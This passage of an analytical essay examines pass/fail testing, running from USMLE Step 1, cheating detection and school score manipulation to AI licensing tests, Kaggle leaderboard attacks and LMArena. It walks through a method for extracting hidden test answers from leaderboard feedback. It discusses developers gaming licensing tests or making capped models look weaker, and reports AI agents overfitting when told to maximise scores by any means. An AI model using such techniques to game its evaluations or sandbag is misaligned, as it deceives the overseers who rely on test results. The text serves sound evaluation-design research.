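The finding is hard to generalise beyond that year. Someone applying in the autumn of 2022 would normally have taken Step 1 in the first half of 2021, when it still had a score. Those with only a pass had taken it unusually late, either because their school scheduled it after clinical rotations or because they had put it off. They also had lower average scores on Step 2 CK and fewer traditional academic distinctions. Statistical adjustment can account for differences that the survey recorded, but those may not include students'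 reasons for delaying the exam. A director who sees 245 on one application and "Pass" on the next might also prefer the first because it carries more information, an advantage that disappears once all applicants have only a pass.

The number of residency posts hardly depends on how Step 1 results are reported. If directors fill the same posts from the same applicants, about the same proportion will match whichever measure the directors use. Displacement would instead affect which applicants match to which programmes and how students spend their time.

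In a 2014 study, McDuff and colleagues found that after the medical school at the University of California, San Diego, switched to pass/fail grades, students did worse on the school's own exams but their Step 1 scores did not change. A plausible explanation is that students worked less for the exams that no longer ranked them and kept working for Step 1, which still did. Step 2 CK is now in a similar position, because it still reports a numerical score while Step 1 is pass/fail.

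How much the shift of pressure to Step 2 CK matters depends partly on how different the two exams are. Step 2 CK tests patient care, so the extra hours of study go into material that students will need more in residency. Prasad and colleagues think students may count this as a major victory. But the two exams favour similar people, since students who do well on one kind of multiple-choice exam tend to do well on the next. Khorsand Askari and colleagues cite research linking Step 2 CK results to earlier performance, including on Step 1, and to the NBME's subject exams during clinical rotations. Practising for multiple-choice exams presumably still helps too.

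One drawback of the move to Step 2 CK is that students usually take it about a year later than Step 1, at the end of their third year or during their fourth. Someone who got a low Step 1 score had time to choose a less competitive specialty or build up other parts of an application. Prasad and colleagues point out that someone who gets a low Step 2 CK score has much less time to change plans.

Clinical grades are worse than Step 2 CK for comparing students from different schools. A 2012 national survey by Alexander and colleagues found that grading systems for clinical rotations varied widely between schools. In 2018, Zaidi and colleagues found that ratings of students' clinical competence depended heavily on the rater. Teherani and colleagues found the same year that small differences in assessed performance led to large differences in honours, which disadvantaged students from groups under-represented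 in medicine. These studies all predate the change to Step 1. They show the problems directors would face if they gave clinical grades more weight, but not whether directors have done so.

A student can also raise a clinical grade without becoming a better doctor, for instance by working hard only when the person who writes the evaluation is watching. Step 2 CK at least gives all students questions from the same content outline and scores their answers the same way.

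### Research, volunteering and clinical learning

Before the change, many students expected to spend less time studying for Step 1 and more on strengthening the rest of their applications. Prasad and colleagues list likely activities, including research, volunteering in clinics for the poor, and leading student clubs. They single out publication counts as easy for residency programmes to screen by. If programmes screened this way, students would have a reason to produce many minor papers, which would repeat the problem of chasing exam points and teach them less medicine than studying for the exam.

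The evidence so far doesn't clearly match this prediction. In Lenze and colleagues' data, applicants with a pass/fail result had fewer traditional distinctions than the others. But they had taken Step 1 late and had planned much of medical school under the old system, so they are a poor test of how students behave when they know from the start that the exam has no score.

Later applications are hard to compare with earlier ones because the standard residency application now limits each person to ten entries for experiences such as work, research and volunteering. A student who would once have listed 15 activities lists ten, so the average number of entries could fall even if students were doing more. The limit also reduces the reward for piling up activities. Because it took effect soon after the first pass/fail results, a simple before-and-after comparison of applications would mix its effects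 with those of pass/fail reporting.

A related worry is that students put less effort into their clinical training. Warm and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Shadow Economy of Effort* that pass/fail grading has had unintended consequences for clinical education and for students' skills in caring for patients. The reasoning is that a student who gets no credit for doing better than a pass on the ward will spend the time on what residency directors do count, such as research or Step 2 CK preparation. They criticize pass/fail grading in general, which many schools had adopted before Step 1 changed, so even if they are right, only part of the loss would be due to the USMLE.

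Students' reactions to earlier grading changes give the argument some support, but any loss of clinical skill is hard to measure. Steady pass rates on Step 2 CK don't rule one out, because a student can do well on a written exam after neglecting patients to study for it. Step 2 Clinical Skills, the USMLE's practical exam, might have detected a decline, but it ended before Step 1 became pass/fail.

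Khorsand Askari and colleagues, however, describe a study of one medical school that moved to pass/fail grading in the first two years. Its students' well-being improved, and their licensing scores, clinical grades and residency placements did not suffer. A separate comparison of 96 US schools found no difference in average Step 1 or Step 2 CK scores between schools with preclinical grades and those without. But in both cases, students still faced a scored Step 1 for most or all of the period, which gave them a reason to learn the material however their school graded them.

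### Cheating

Students who are sure to pass Step 1 no longer have a reason to cheat on it, but those who might fail have as much reason as before. They are a large group, since about a quarter of first-time candidates from foreign schools fail.

In the largest recent case, the USMLE programme invalidated results associated with Nepal in 2024. The case covered earlier Step scores in general, so it doesn't show whether pass/fail reporting increased or reduced cheating on Step 1. USMLE regularly checks results for unusual patterns, and in this case it also required validation exams. These exams test its suspicions fairly directly, because someone who knew the material the first time should be able to pass again.

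The programme keeps the details of its methods private, but the basic statistics behind such investigations are simple. Exams mix questions that earlier candidates have seen with new ones. Suppose a candidate answers 95 of 100 old questions correctly but only 60 of 100 new ones of equal difficulty. The gap of 35 percentage points is more than six times its standard error of about 5 points, so chance is very unlikely to explain it. Unusually fast correct answers to long questions would also suggest that the candidate had seen those questions before.

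Shared mistakes can be even more revealing, because two well-prepared candidates will agree on many correct answers but have less reason to choose the same wrong ones. If two candidates miss the same 20 questions and have a 50% chance of picking the same wrong option on each, the chance that they match on all 20 is about one in a million. Matching errors can mean that both memorised the same faulty answer key.

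An investigator who searches the whole pool must allow for coincidence. Fifty thousand candidates form about 1.25 billion pairs, so some one-in-a-million coincidences will occur among innocent people. The evidence of a leak is stronger when the odd results cluster in one place, as they did here, but the evidence against any one person remains weaker, which is presumably part of why the programme offered people another exam.

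Latika Giri, a Nepali doctor, and her colleague Swechha Shrestha sued the NBME, alleging that it had thrown out their scores because of their ethnicity and national origin. They also wanted to represent others in the case. According to Bloomberg Law's *Nepali Test-Takers Fail in Bias Suit Against Medical Examiners* (2025), Judge Christopher Cooper of the federal district court in Washington dismissed the suit on 27 January 2025. He held that the two doctors had given up their claims by signing release forms, and that in any case they had not stated a valid claim of discrimination, so he did not have to decide whether anyone had seen the questions beforehand.

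The NBME can do this kind of investigation as easily under pass/fail reporting as before, because it still has every candidate's answers to every question. But outsiders have lost a check. A residency director who might once have wondered about a score of 265 from an applicant with weak grades now sees only that the applicant passed.

### Fewer test dates

Candidates can currently take the Steps on most working days, at about 335 test centres in the United States and Canada and about 100 elsewhere. This is convenient, but it lets candidates share questions with others who test later. In June 2026, USMLE (2026) announced that it would instead offer the Steps on a small number of fixed dates. It first planned to start in 2028, but later moved the start to January 2029 to give schools more time to adjust their policies and curricula.

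Under the plan, USMLE will hold 17 sittings of Step 1 each year, 14 of Step 2 CK and 14 of Step 3, with each Step 3 sitting spread over two consecutive days. In USMLE's *A Letter to the Medical Education Community*, the heads of the NBME and the Federation of State Medical Boards wrote that candidates were already harvesting and sharing questions, and that the evidence suggested this would get worse under current practices. They added that today's security problems differ fundamentally from those of less than a decade ago, and that most high-stakes exams, including the medical school admission test, already use limited dates.

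Fixed dates help because candidates who sit the exam at the same time have little chance to help one another. A leak mainly helps people at later sittings, and with 17 sittings a year, the NBME has about three weeks on average between sittings to check the results and withdraw questions that seem to have leaked. It can also use different sets of questions on different dates. Fixed dates help less if the NBME reuses questions often, since a memorised question that reappears is as valuable after three weeks as after one day.

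The new system doesn't address other ways of raising a result without learning more medicine, such as drilling exam technique. It also isn't a response to pass/fail reporting, because it applies equally to the two Steps that still have scores. USMLE (2026) says that the aim is to protect the value of the results and that the decision is final. A panel of educators, examinees, state board members and members of the public is advising on how to carry it out. According to USMLE, the panel's first meeting covered the spread of exam dates, the capacity of test centres and how to handle disrupted sittings. The panel will meet again in 2027.

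The main drawback for students will be less choice about when to test. Test centres will take only USMLE candidates on the fixed dates, and the programme plans to add more centres, but it accepts that some people will not get the date or place they want. The problem is worst for those who fail and must retake the exam before they can continue their training. Students at US MD schools made 2,098 repeat attempts at Step 1 in 2025, about two and a half times as many as in 2019. USMLE has asked schools to reconsider rules that require students to pass a Step by a certain point before progressing, because under those rules a student who narrowly fails could lose months of training while waiting for a seat.

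## How school pass marks redirect effort

An extra point on Step 1 now matters only if it turns a fail into a pass, which is much more likely for a student close to the pass mark. Schools have long used pass marks, and economists have measured how teachers and pupils respond to them.

### The value of one more point

Suppose that passing is worth an amount B to a candidate. The candidate's true level is q, the pass mark is c, and measurement error is normal with standard deviation σ. The candidate passes if q plus the error comes to at least c. A small gain in q raises the chance of this by the height of the bell curve at the pass mark, so each extra point is worth

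(B/σ) · φ((c − q)/σ)

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve. It is about 0.40 at the centre, 0.054 two standard deviations away and 0.0044 three standard deviations away.

On Step 1, the pass mark is 196 and σ was about 6 points. For a student whose true level is 196, the chance of passing rises by about 6.6 percentage points per extra point. That rate falls to 0.9 at 208, two standard deviations above the mark, and to 0.07 at 214, three standard deviations above. The curve is symmetrical, so the rate is also 0.9 for a student at 184, but 12 more points would raise that student's chance of passing from about 2% to 50%.

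If the reward instead rose evenly with the score, reaching B over 100 points, each extra point would be worth B/100 to every student. With a pass mark, an extra point is worth more than six times that to a student right at the mark, but less than B/100 to anyone more than about 12 points away. A more precise exam concentrates the incentive further. If σ were 3 instead of 6, a point would be worth twice as much at the mark and almost nothing 12 points from it.

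Points gained by gaming count towards a pass as much as points gained by learning. Compared with a reward that rises evenly with the score, a pass mark therefore gives most candidates less reason to game and those near the mark more.

The formula describes small gains from a given level, but people who haven't prepared yet can choose what level to aim for. *Incentivizing Agents through Ratings* (Xiao, 2024) models people who choose how much to invest in their own quality, and whose pay equals the quality employers infer from their test result. If the result reveals quality exactly, each person stops investing when further improvement would cost more than it adds to their pay. Under pass/fail, everyone either fails or does just enough to pass.

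For example, suppose that reaching quality q takes effort q²/(2a) for someone of ability a. With full disclosure, people of ability 0.5, 0.6 and 1.2 would choose qualities of 0.5, 0.6 and 1.2. With a pass mark of 1.1, the first would give up, because passing would take effort of 1.21 and bring a reward of only 1.1. The second would work much harder and reach 1.1, because failing brings no reward. The third would drop slightly, to 1.1.

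Whether average quality rises depends on how ability is distributed. Xiao proves that pass/fail does as well as any other report if higher levels of ability are at least as common as lower ones. If ability follows a bell curve, the best report shows only a fail for everyone below a minimum and exact results for the rest, much as Step 2 CK does. But in this model people can improve their results only by improving their quality, so we can't use it to estimate how much they would game the test.

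### Pupils near the mark

A teacher has to divide time among a class. If the school is judged by how many pupils pass, an hour spent on a pupil just below the pass mark is likely to help the school more than an hour spent on one far below or far above it. Education researchers call favoring pupils near the mark educational triage.

The No Child Left Behind Act, a US federal law of 2001, gave schools a reason to practise it. Schools had to meet targets for pupils' test results, both overall and for groups such as poor or disabled pupils, and a school that missed the target for any one group failed for the year. High-poverty schools that received federal funds and failed repeatedly had to offer tutoring and transfers to other schools, and in principle the state could take them over.

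In *Left Behind by Design*, Neal and Schanzenbach (2010) studied Chicago's public schools, where the district introduced similar rules in 1996, six years before the federal law took effect there. After both changes, reading and maths scores rose noticeably among pupils in the middle of the achievement range, but not among the weakest. The proficiency mark differed between grades and years, so the researchers could examine whether the gains depended on where it was set. They concluded that teachers had shifted their attention towards pupils near the current mark.

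Something else could have helped middling pupils in Chicago in one of those years, but that is less likely to have happened in both. But the scores are only indirect evidence of how teachers spent their time, and they don't show whether pupils gained from better teaching or more test practice.

North Carolina raised its pass marks for maths in 2006 and for reading in 2008. The share of pupils counted as proficient fell from 89% to 64% in maths and from 88% to 59% in reading. Lauen and Gaddis (2012), in *Accountability Pressure, Academic Standards, and Educational Triage*, used records of about 500,000 pupils aged roughly 8 to 14 to compare schools that had missed their federal targets the year before with schools that had met them. They then looked at how the difference changed when the pass marks rose.

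In maths, the effect of missing the targets on the next year's scores rose for all three groups, but it rose most for pupils near the mark. Their increase was 0.22 standard deviations, compared with about 0.15 for pupils well below the mark and 0.11 for those well above it. In reading, the effect rose by 0.07 for pupils near the mark, by about as much for the weakest pupils, and by roughly nothing for the strongest. Schools were not assigned at random, and Lauen and Gaddis acknowledge that other changes within the schools could have affected the results.

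Other research has found little triage. States phased in the federal law grade by grade, so Ballou and Springer (2017), in *Has NCLB Encouraged Educational Triage?*, could compare maths results in the same grade before and after they began to count. They generally found no evidence that pupils near the mark gained at the expense of much weaker ones, and only inconsistent signs that the strongest pupils lost out. Ladd and Lauen (2010), in *Status vs. Growth*, used ten years of North Carolina records to compare pressure to get pupils over the mark with pressure to raise each pupil's score. Pupils below the mark gained under both, with little or no sign that schools ignored the weakest.

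How high the pass mark is set may explain some of the disagreement. When nearly nine in ten pupils pass, as they did in North Carolina before 2006, few are far below the mark, and a school can help them all. A school has more reason to choose which pupils to help when four in ten fail. Teachers may also be unwilling to neglect a struggling child whatever the incentives, or unable to teach one part of a class without teaching the rest.

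### Teachers who lifted scores over the mark

In New York, teachers changed the scores themselves. To graduate from high school, pupils there had to pass state exams called the Regents in five core subjects. The exams were scored from 0 to 100, with pass marks at 55 and 65 for different diplomas. Teachers at the pupil's own school marked the papers, including essays and other open questions, and had to mark maths and science papers a second time if the score was between 60 and 64.

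Dee, Dobbie and colleagues (2019), in *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, examined 1.6 million exams that about 515,000 New York City pupils took between 2004 and 2010. They fitted a smooth curve to the scores away from the pass marks to estimate how many pupils would have received each score under unbiased marking. The real distribution had fewer scores than the curve just below each pass mark and more at or just above it. From these differences, they estimated that teachers had raised about 44% of the scores that would otherwise have fallen just short, or about 6% of all exams. Andrews (2016) reports that pupils were five times as likely to get 65 as 64 in English, and 14 times as likely in history.

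Correcting marking errors honestly would not produce this pattern, because it would lower some scores as well as raise others. The city's tests for younger pupils also had important pass marks, but the state marked them centrally, and their scores showed no such jump.

The *Wall Street Journal* exposed the practice in February 2011. That May, the state banned schools from re-marking papers because of their final score. New York City tried central marking by teachers from other schools in about half its high schools in June 2012 and extended it to all of them by June 2013. The table gives the estimated share of scores just below 65 that teachers raised. The figures for 2010 are higher than the 44% average partly because they leave out the cutoff at 55, which by then mattered to very few pupils.

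| June exams | Schools that tried central marking in 2012 | Other schools |
|---|---|---|
| 2010, old rules | 73% | 62% |
| 2011, no second marking | 17% | 13% |
| 2012, central marking in the first group only | 0.4% | 12% |
| 2013, central marking everywhere | about zero | about zero |

The ban on second marking removed most of the manipulation, and central marking removed the rest. Because the ban came first, nobody knows whether central marking would have been enough by itself.

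Dee and colleagues studied the effects of lifted scores by comparing pupils who scored around the mark with those who scored safely above it, before and after the reforms. They estimated that a lifted score raised a pupil's chance of graduating within four years by 17 percentage points but lowered the chance of completing the courses for an advanced diploma by about 10 points, though the second estimate is much less certain. Once teachers stopped lifting scores, many pupils who failed studied more and retook the exam, and some did much better the second time. These pupils would have learned less if teachers had lifted their scores.

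### Who carries the stakes

On Step 1, the student taking the exam has the most to lose and no part in the marking. A student confident of passing can study less and spend the time on something else, as the students at Nova Southeastern seem to have done. In Chicago, the school faced the penalties and taught many pupils, so it could respond by shifting effort from some pupils to others.

New York is harder to classify because pupils needed the passes to graduate and schools needed them for their official ratings. But Dee and colleagues found no sign that pressure on schools caused the manipulation. Teachers had lifted an even larger share of near misses in 2001 and 2002, before the school ratings began. Schools that had missed their federal targets lifted 44.1% of near misses, compared with 43.8% at schools that had met them. In an experiment, schools that were offered bonuses of up to $3,000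 per staff member, partly for better Regents results, lifted slightly fewer scores than schools without the offer.

Teachers most likely manipulated marks to spare pupils the consequences of narrowly failing. The practice also seems to have depended on which teachers did the marking. A school's past rate of manipulation in a subject predicted its later rate well if the same teachers stayed, but very poorly if all of them had left. Markers can therefore distort results around a pass mark even if they have no personal stake in the outcome.

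A study from Malawi shows that a pass mark can also backfire when pupils themselves face the consequences. In a 2015 experiment by Berry and colleagues, some pupils could win an award of about $9.70 by finishing in the top 15% on an exam, while a control group could not. Imai, Nishida and Okamoto (2026), in *Evaluating Threshold Policies in Randomized Threshold Designs*, used the results to separate the effect of receiving the award from that of having the target. Receiving the award appeared to raise scores the following year, but having the target appeared to lower them by more than twice as much, so the scheme did harm overall.

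Imai and colleagues suggest that the demanding target discouraged pupils. Their estimate applies to those who ended up right at the cut-off, who should have the strongest incentive to work under the formula. Those pupils may not have known how close they were, or the reward may have weakened their interest in studying for its own sake. The estimate also relies on the assumption that the offer didn't much change how pupils ranked against one another. A top-15% target is also a quota, unlike the pass mark on a licensing exam, which everyone can meet.

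### Which AI developers would be near a mark

An AI developer prepares the model for the test and gains or loses from the result. If it also runs the test, it controls the marking, as the New York teachers did, and has a stronger motive to misuse that control. An outside examiner could remove that control, as central marking did in New York. But the developer could still concentrate its effort as Chicago's schools did. If a licence required passes in ten areas, a developer would have most reason to work on the areas where its model was close to failing, either by improving the model or by training it on questions like those in the test.

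Suppose a licence required 80% on a 500-question test, where the standard error is about 1.8 percentage points. For a model whose true accuracy is 80%, one more percentage point of accuracy would raise the chance of passing by about 21 points. A model whose true accuracy is about 85.5% would already be almost certain to pass, so the same improvement would raise its chance by a tenth of a point at most. The licence would therefore give the first model's developer a strong reason to game the test and the second model's developer almost none.

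On tests of minimum competence, the largest AI companies would mostly be in the second developer's position, since their models already score far above the pass mark on medical licensing questions. Developers near the mark would more often be small companies, or companies selling cheap models that run on a phone. Gaming would therefore concentrate among borderline products, where a wrong pass is most likely to put an inadequate system into use. Raising the mark as models improved would bring stronger developers close to it and give them the same incentive to game the test.

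Companies could rank differently on safety tests. A model that answers medical questions well may still be bad at refusing dangerous requests, so a leading company could be close to failing. If a rule instead capped a dangerous ability, the most capable models would be nearest the limit, and their developers would have a reason to make them look weaker.

A developer that can run the test privately before submitting a model also knows roughly how much more it needs, like a teacher looking at a score of 64, and can keep adjusting the model until it passes. If many developers did this, results would pile up just above the mark, as they did in New York. But the New York data covered 1.6 million exams. A regulator that licensed a few dozen models a year would have too few results to detect such a pattern, so it would need to keep its questions secret and run the final test itself.

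## Machine-learning competitions that limit score feedback

Keeping test questions secret doesn't fully protect them, because the reported results also carry information about the answers. Organisers of machine-learning competitions have dealt with this problem for years. On Kaggle, the most widely used platform, entrants get a set of test questions without the answers. They submit their system's answers, see a score on a public leaderboard, adjust the system and try again. After enough rounds, a system can fit those particular questions without getting better at the task, whether or not the entrant intends it. Researchers call this adaptive overfitting.

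Kaggle bases the public scores on only some of the questions. Scores on the rest determine the winner, and entrants don't see those scores until the competition ends.

### How scores give away answers

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that lets an entrant with no skill climb a public leaderboard. Suppose the test has 10,000 yes/no questions, and the entrant submits 400 answer sheets filled in at random. Each should score about 50%, with a standard deviation of half a percentage point. The entrant flips every answer on the sheets that scored below 50%, so a sheet that scored 49.6% would now score 50.4%, agreeing with the hidden answers slightly more often than it disagrees. The entrant then takes the majority answer to each question across all the sheets and submits the result.

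The flipped sheets are right about 50.4% of the time on average, so the correct answer to a question leads by about 3.2 votes out of 400. The standard deviation of that lead is 20 votes, so the average lead is only 0.16 standard deviations, and the correct answer wins the vote about 56% of the time. For k sheets and n questions, the gain over 50% is roughly (1/π)√(k/n) when k is much smaller than n, so quadrupling the number of sheets doubles the gain. Short tests are much easier to attack, and 400 sheets would score about 76% on a test of 500 questions.

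Blum and Hardt's version discards the sheets that score under half instead of flipping them, which leaves about 200 votes and a final score of about 54.5%. In both versions, the entrant learns only some answers to this test and would still score 50% on new questions.

### What a pass or fail gives away

The attack uses only whether each sheet scored above or below half, so an organiser who reported only pass or fail, with the pass mark at 50%, would not stop it. Exact scores would help the entrant only a little more, because giving extra weight to the sheets whose scores were furthest from 50% would raise the final score from about 56% to 58%.

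If the pass mark is instead as high as 80%, it lies 60 standard deviations above the expected score of a random sheet, so all 400 sheets fail, as the entrant already knew they would. A result reveals more when it was more uncertain beforehand. A pass/fail result with even odds carries one bit of information, while one with a 1% chance of a pass carries about 0.08 bits on average.

An entrant near the pass mark can still learn a lot from pass/fail results. Suppose its two systems each get 80% of the 10,000 questions right but disagree on 2,000 of them. The entrant submits 400 answer sheets, picking one system's answer at random for each disputed question. About half of the sheets pass, and the same majority vote then gets about 64% of the disputed questions right instead of 50%. The total score rises from 80% to nearly 83%, although neither system has improved.

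An entrant that only wants a licence doesn't need this trick, because it can stop at the first answer sheet that passes. If the examiner bars further attempts after a pass, as the USMLE normally does, every earlier reply must have been "fail". The entrant could therefore have chosen all its answer sheets in advance, so it can't use the replies to work out the hidden answers. It can still pass by luck if it tries many times.

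### The Ladder and the reusable holdout

Blum and Hardt wanted a leaderboard that could still show progress, so they proposed an algorithm called the Ladder. The organiser first chooses a margin, such as one percentage point, and then proceeds as follows:

1. Score the first submission, round the score to the nearest multiple of the margin and show it.
2. Score each later submission without showing the result.
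3. If the new score beats the best one shown so far by more than the margin, round it and show it as the new best.
4. Otherwise, show the old best again.

With a margin of one point, the displayed score can improve only about 100 times, however many submissions there are. Blum and Hardt use this limit to count every sequence of replies that an entrant could receive, and then bound the error across all of them. With a suitable margin, the gap between the displayed score and the true level of the best system so far is, with high probability, at most a constant times

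(log(kn)/n)^(1/3).

The number of submissions k appears only inside a logarithm, whereas the error with exact scores can grow in proportion to √k. The guarantee is loose when there are few submissions. With 10,000 questions and 400 submissions, it is about 11 points, ignoring the constant factor, which is more than the 6 points that the attack gains from exact scores. With 10,000 submissions, it rises only to about 12 points, while the attack would gain about 29. In *Climbing a shaky ladder*, Hardt (2017) improved the dependence on the number of questions from n^(−1/3) to n^(−0.4) by adding randomness.

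The Ladder performs better in practice than its guarantee suggests. When Blum and Hardt simulated the attack on 4,000 questions, it produced only a small bias, because each new record is harder to beat than the last. Among 400 random answer sheets, only six or seven would set a record even without a margin. They also reran a Kaggle photo competition with 1,785 submissions, using a version of the Ladder that requires an improvement of about one standard error. The ranking hardly changed, so the Ladder did not interfere with honest entrants.

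One person with many accounts can weaken this protection by starting a new Ladder on each. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of test questions needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork et al., 2015) introduced the reusable holdout, which suits an analyst who has training examples as well as a hidden set. Its algorithm, Thresholdout, compares a system's scores on the two sets. If the scores are close, the analyst gets the training score, which reveals almost nothing about the hidden set. If they differ by more than a threshold, the analyst gets the hidden score with random noise added, and this uses up part of a fixed budget. Once the budget runs out, the algorithm stops answering.

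Thresholdout's noise ensures that no single hidden example has much effect on any reply. According to *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019), such methods can support quadratically more queries than ordinary scoring in the worst case. For leaderboards, though, Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) recommends the Ladder as more accurate. An outside examiner of a commercial AI system may also lack the training data that Thresholdout needs.

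### Overfitting in real competitions

*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) found little sign that entrants overfit, although severe overfitting is possible in theory. It compared public scores in 120 Kaggle competitions with scores on the test data that decided the winner. Of the 34 competitions scored by simple accuracy, 29 had average gaps of no more than about two points, and the public score was below the final score about as often as above it. The other five had very small test sets, test data from very few people, or public and final test data that were not comparable.

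Even the busiest competition, with about 35,000 submissions, showed no large effect. Roelofs and colleagues found some signs of overfitting among the top tenth of submissions, but usually of less than one point. They suggest 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum and question whether limits on reusing a test make machine learning more reliable.

Their doubt is fair for ordinary competitions but weaker for licensing. Kaggle limited resubmissions and chose winners using questions on which entrants had seen no scores, so gaming the public leaderboard would not have improved anyone's final ranking. The study therefore shows how much people overfit while trying to build good systems, not how much they would if the reused test decided who got a licence.

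Several things may explain the small effects. Blum and Hardt suggest that researchers who pay attention only to clear improvements are in effect using the Ladder. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* argues that competing models make similar mistakes, so a thousand submissions give far fewer than a thousand independent chances of a lucky score. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, prove that attacks gain less when questions have more possible answers. A test with five options per question is therefore safer than the yes/no test in the example.

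More recent experiments also find mostly small effects. In *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025), Schneider, Bischl and Feurer studied automated searches for the best training settings and found no harm from overfitting in about 60% of runs. For *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026), Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert trained 36,000 models and deliberately chose settings using the test itself. On the image benchmark CIFAR-10, this gained nothing in 48% of runs, nearly always because a separate validation set led to the same choice. In 20 of 24 comparisons across the three main benchmarks, the average gain was smaller than ordinary variation between runs.

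Fregonara and colleagues conclude that tuning on the test is fairly harmless if everyone does it, because the ranking barely changes. This doesn't hold for a pass mark. If every score rises by one point, the ranking stays the same, but systems that were up to a point below the mark now pass.

### Language models and AI research agents

Developers can also overfit a language-model benchmark without retraining the model, by trying many prompts and reporting the best score. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this with eleven models on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. The winning prompt's score could be too high, sometimes by enough to change the conclusion about whether tuning had helped. Their method reduces the problem by choosing among prompts on one set of questions and measuring performance on another.

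Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, tested how much AI agents need exact scores when they develop machine-learning models on their own. In one condition, the agents saw a score for each model they submitted. In the other, they learned only whether the model had beaten their previous best. The agents with this one-bit feedback did as well as those that saw scores, or slightly better, on separate test data in all eight tasks. In the five classification tasks, scores on the reused and separate data differed by at most 1.9 points.

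This suggests that an examiner could withhold exact scores without much harm to honest development. But a fixed pass mark is less helpful to developers than a comparison with their previous best. If the pass mark were 90%, a developer whose system improved from 60% to 85% would see only two fails, so it would need its own practice questions to measure progress.

The same agents overfitted heavily when Bertran and colleagues gave them the validation examples and told them to maximise the score by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on separate data. A fresh agent, given a short description of the method but not the examples, failed to reproduce the results from all 38 overfitted checkpoints and from only six of the other 64. A regulator might use a similar check, though it would be expensive for a very large model.

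Apparent overfitting can also come from poor scoring. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 30 past Kaggle competitions. When the agents chose their own validation data and reported their own results, their average standing after 72 hours was around the 56th percentile of human entrants, no better than after 24 hours. With fixed, hidden questions and external scoring, it rose from about the 72nd percentile to the 76th between 24 and 72 hours. Hambardzumyan and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement in the first setup to lucky data splits and faulty scoring code, because choosing the final system on a further unseen set made little difference.

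Benchmarks that report several results at once are easier to exploit. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) attacked four language-model benchmarks. They submitted systems that chose at random which of two models would answer each prompt, then combined the choices that had scored well, much as in Blum and Hardt's attack. In one version, the attacker saw a submission's overall score only when it set a new record. In the other, the attacker saw a submission's scores on every task unless an earlier submission had scored at least as high on every task and higher on at least one.

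The final system came first on the reused questions but not on separate ones in 49% of trials on average with overall records and in 95% with task scores. These attacks used between 2,048 and 32,768 submissions, far more than a regulator would allow, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often the problem arises in ordinary development. They also prove that naming only the winner, without scores, doesn't remove the problem in the worst case if there are enough different ways to rank the systems.

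This is a reason to be careful about reporting separate licensing results for different areas. If a developer had to pass in ten areas and got a pass or fail for each, each attempt could reveal up to ten bits, and the developer could keep submitting after passing nine. A single overall result would reveal less, but it wouldn't tell the developer which weakness to fix.

### Retaking a pass/fail test

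New questions on every attempt would stop developers from using old results to find the answers, but a developer could still pass by luck on a retake, as a borderline USMLE candidate can. Suppose the test has 500 questions and a pass mark of 90%. A system that is right 88% of the time should fail, but it has about a 9% chance of passing on one attempt and about a 62% chance of passing at least once in ten.

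| True accuracy | Passes within 1 attempt | Within 2 | Within 4 | Within 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 0.07% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| 88% | 9% | 18% | 32% | 62% |
| 92% | 95% | 99.8% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

Retakes do little for a system well below the passing mark, but they greatly help one just below it. They also protect good systems. A system that is right 92% of the time has about a 5% chance of failing a single attempt, and one retake nearly eliminates that risk. Further retakes mainly benefit systems that should fail.

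A longer test reduces both kinds of error. With 2,000 questions, the 88% system would have about a 0.3% chance of passing a single attempt and about a 3% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. The examiner could also combine the answers from all attempts instead of accepting the best one, though this would be unfair to a developer who had improved the system between attempts.

### Attempt limits and fresh questions

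Limiting attempts reduces both the chance of passing by luck and the amount of information about the test that leaks through the results. Bertran and colleagues use a standard bound on the gap between a system's score and its true level, which depends on how many different systems the examiner's replies could lead to. For one system fixed in advance and tested on 10,000 questions, the gap is at most 1.4 points with 95% confidence. If a developer could use 400 pass/fail results freely to design its final system, the bound would rise to about 12 points. If the developer had to stop at the first pass, the bound would be 2.2 points for 400 attempts and 1.7 for ten.

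The limit has to apply to the developer, or to closely related systems as a group. Otherwise a company could change one setting and enter the result as a new product. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026), which discusses how to run such competitions, notes that organisers always cap submissions per correctly identified participant. *Data-Efficient Challenges in Visual Inductive Priors* (2025) reports that the organisers of one series of competitions saw signs that entrants had evaded the cap by registering several accounts, but could not prove it and took no action. A regulator that licenses companies could check identities more easily, but it would still have to decide when a modified model counts as a new one.

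Fresh questions are expensive to write, and each new set has to be about as hard as the last for the pass mark to keep its meaning. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) suggests keeping several test sets and turning each into a practice set after one round. A regulator could do this by testing all applicants on the same new set on a fixed date, then releasing it to show applicants where their systems went wrong. If the regulator had to reuse questions, it could at least follow *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard* (2017) and base the final decision only on questions for which nobody had yet received a result.

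## Public AI leaderboards and the pressure to publish numbers

Kaggle hides the scores that decide a competition until it is over. Public leaderboards for AI models have no end date, and developers can often see how a model scores before they decide whether to release it. A high rank brings publicity, so developers have a reason to keep testing models until one ranks high.

### How LMArena turns votes into a rating

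The best-known leaderboard of this kind started in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, later became LMArena and is now called Arena. Visitors type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models, and vote for the better answer or declare a tie. Because visitors can ask whatever they like, a developer can't simply train a model on a fixed list of answers.

Counting wins would favour models that happened to face weak opponents. The site instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that gives each AI model i a strength π_i and takes the probability that i beats j to be

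π_i / (π_i + π_j)

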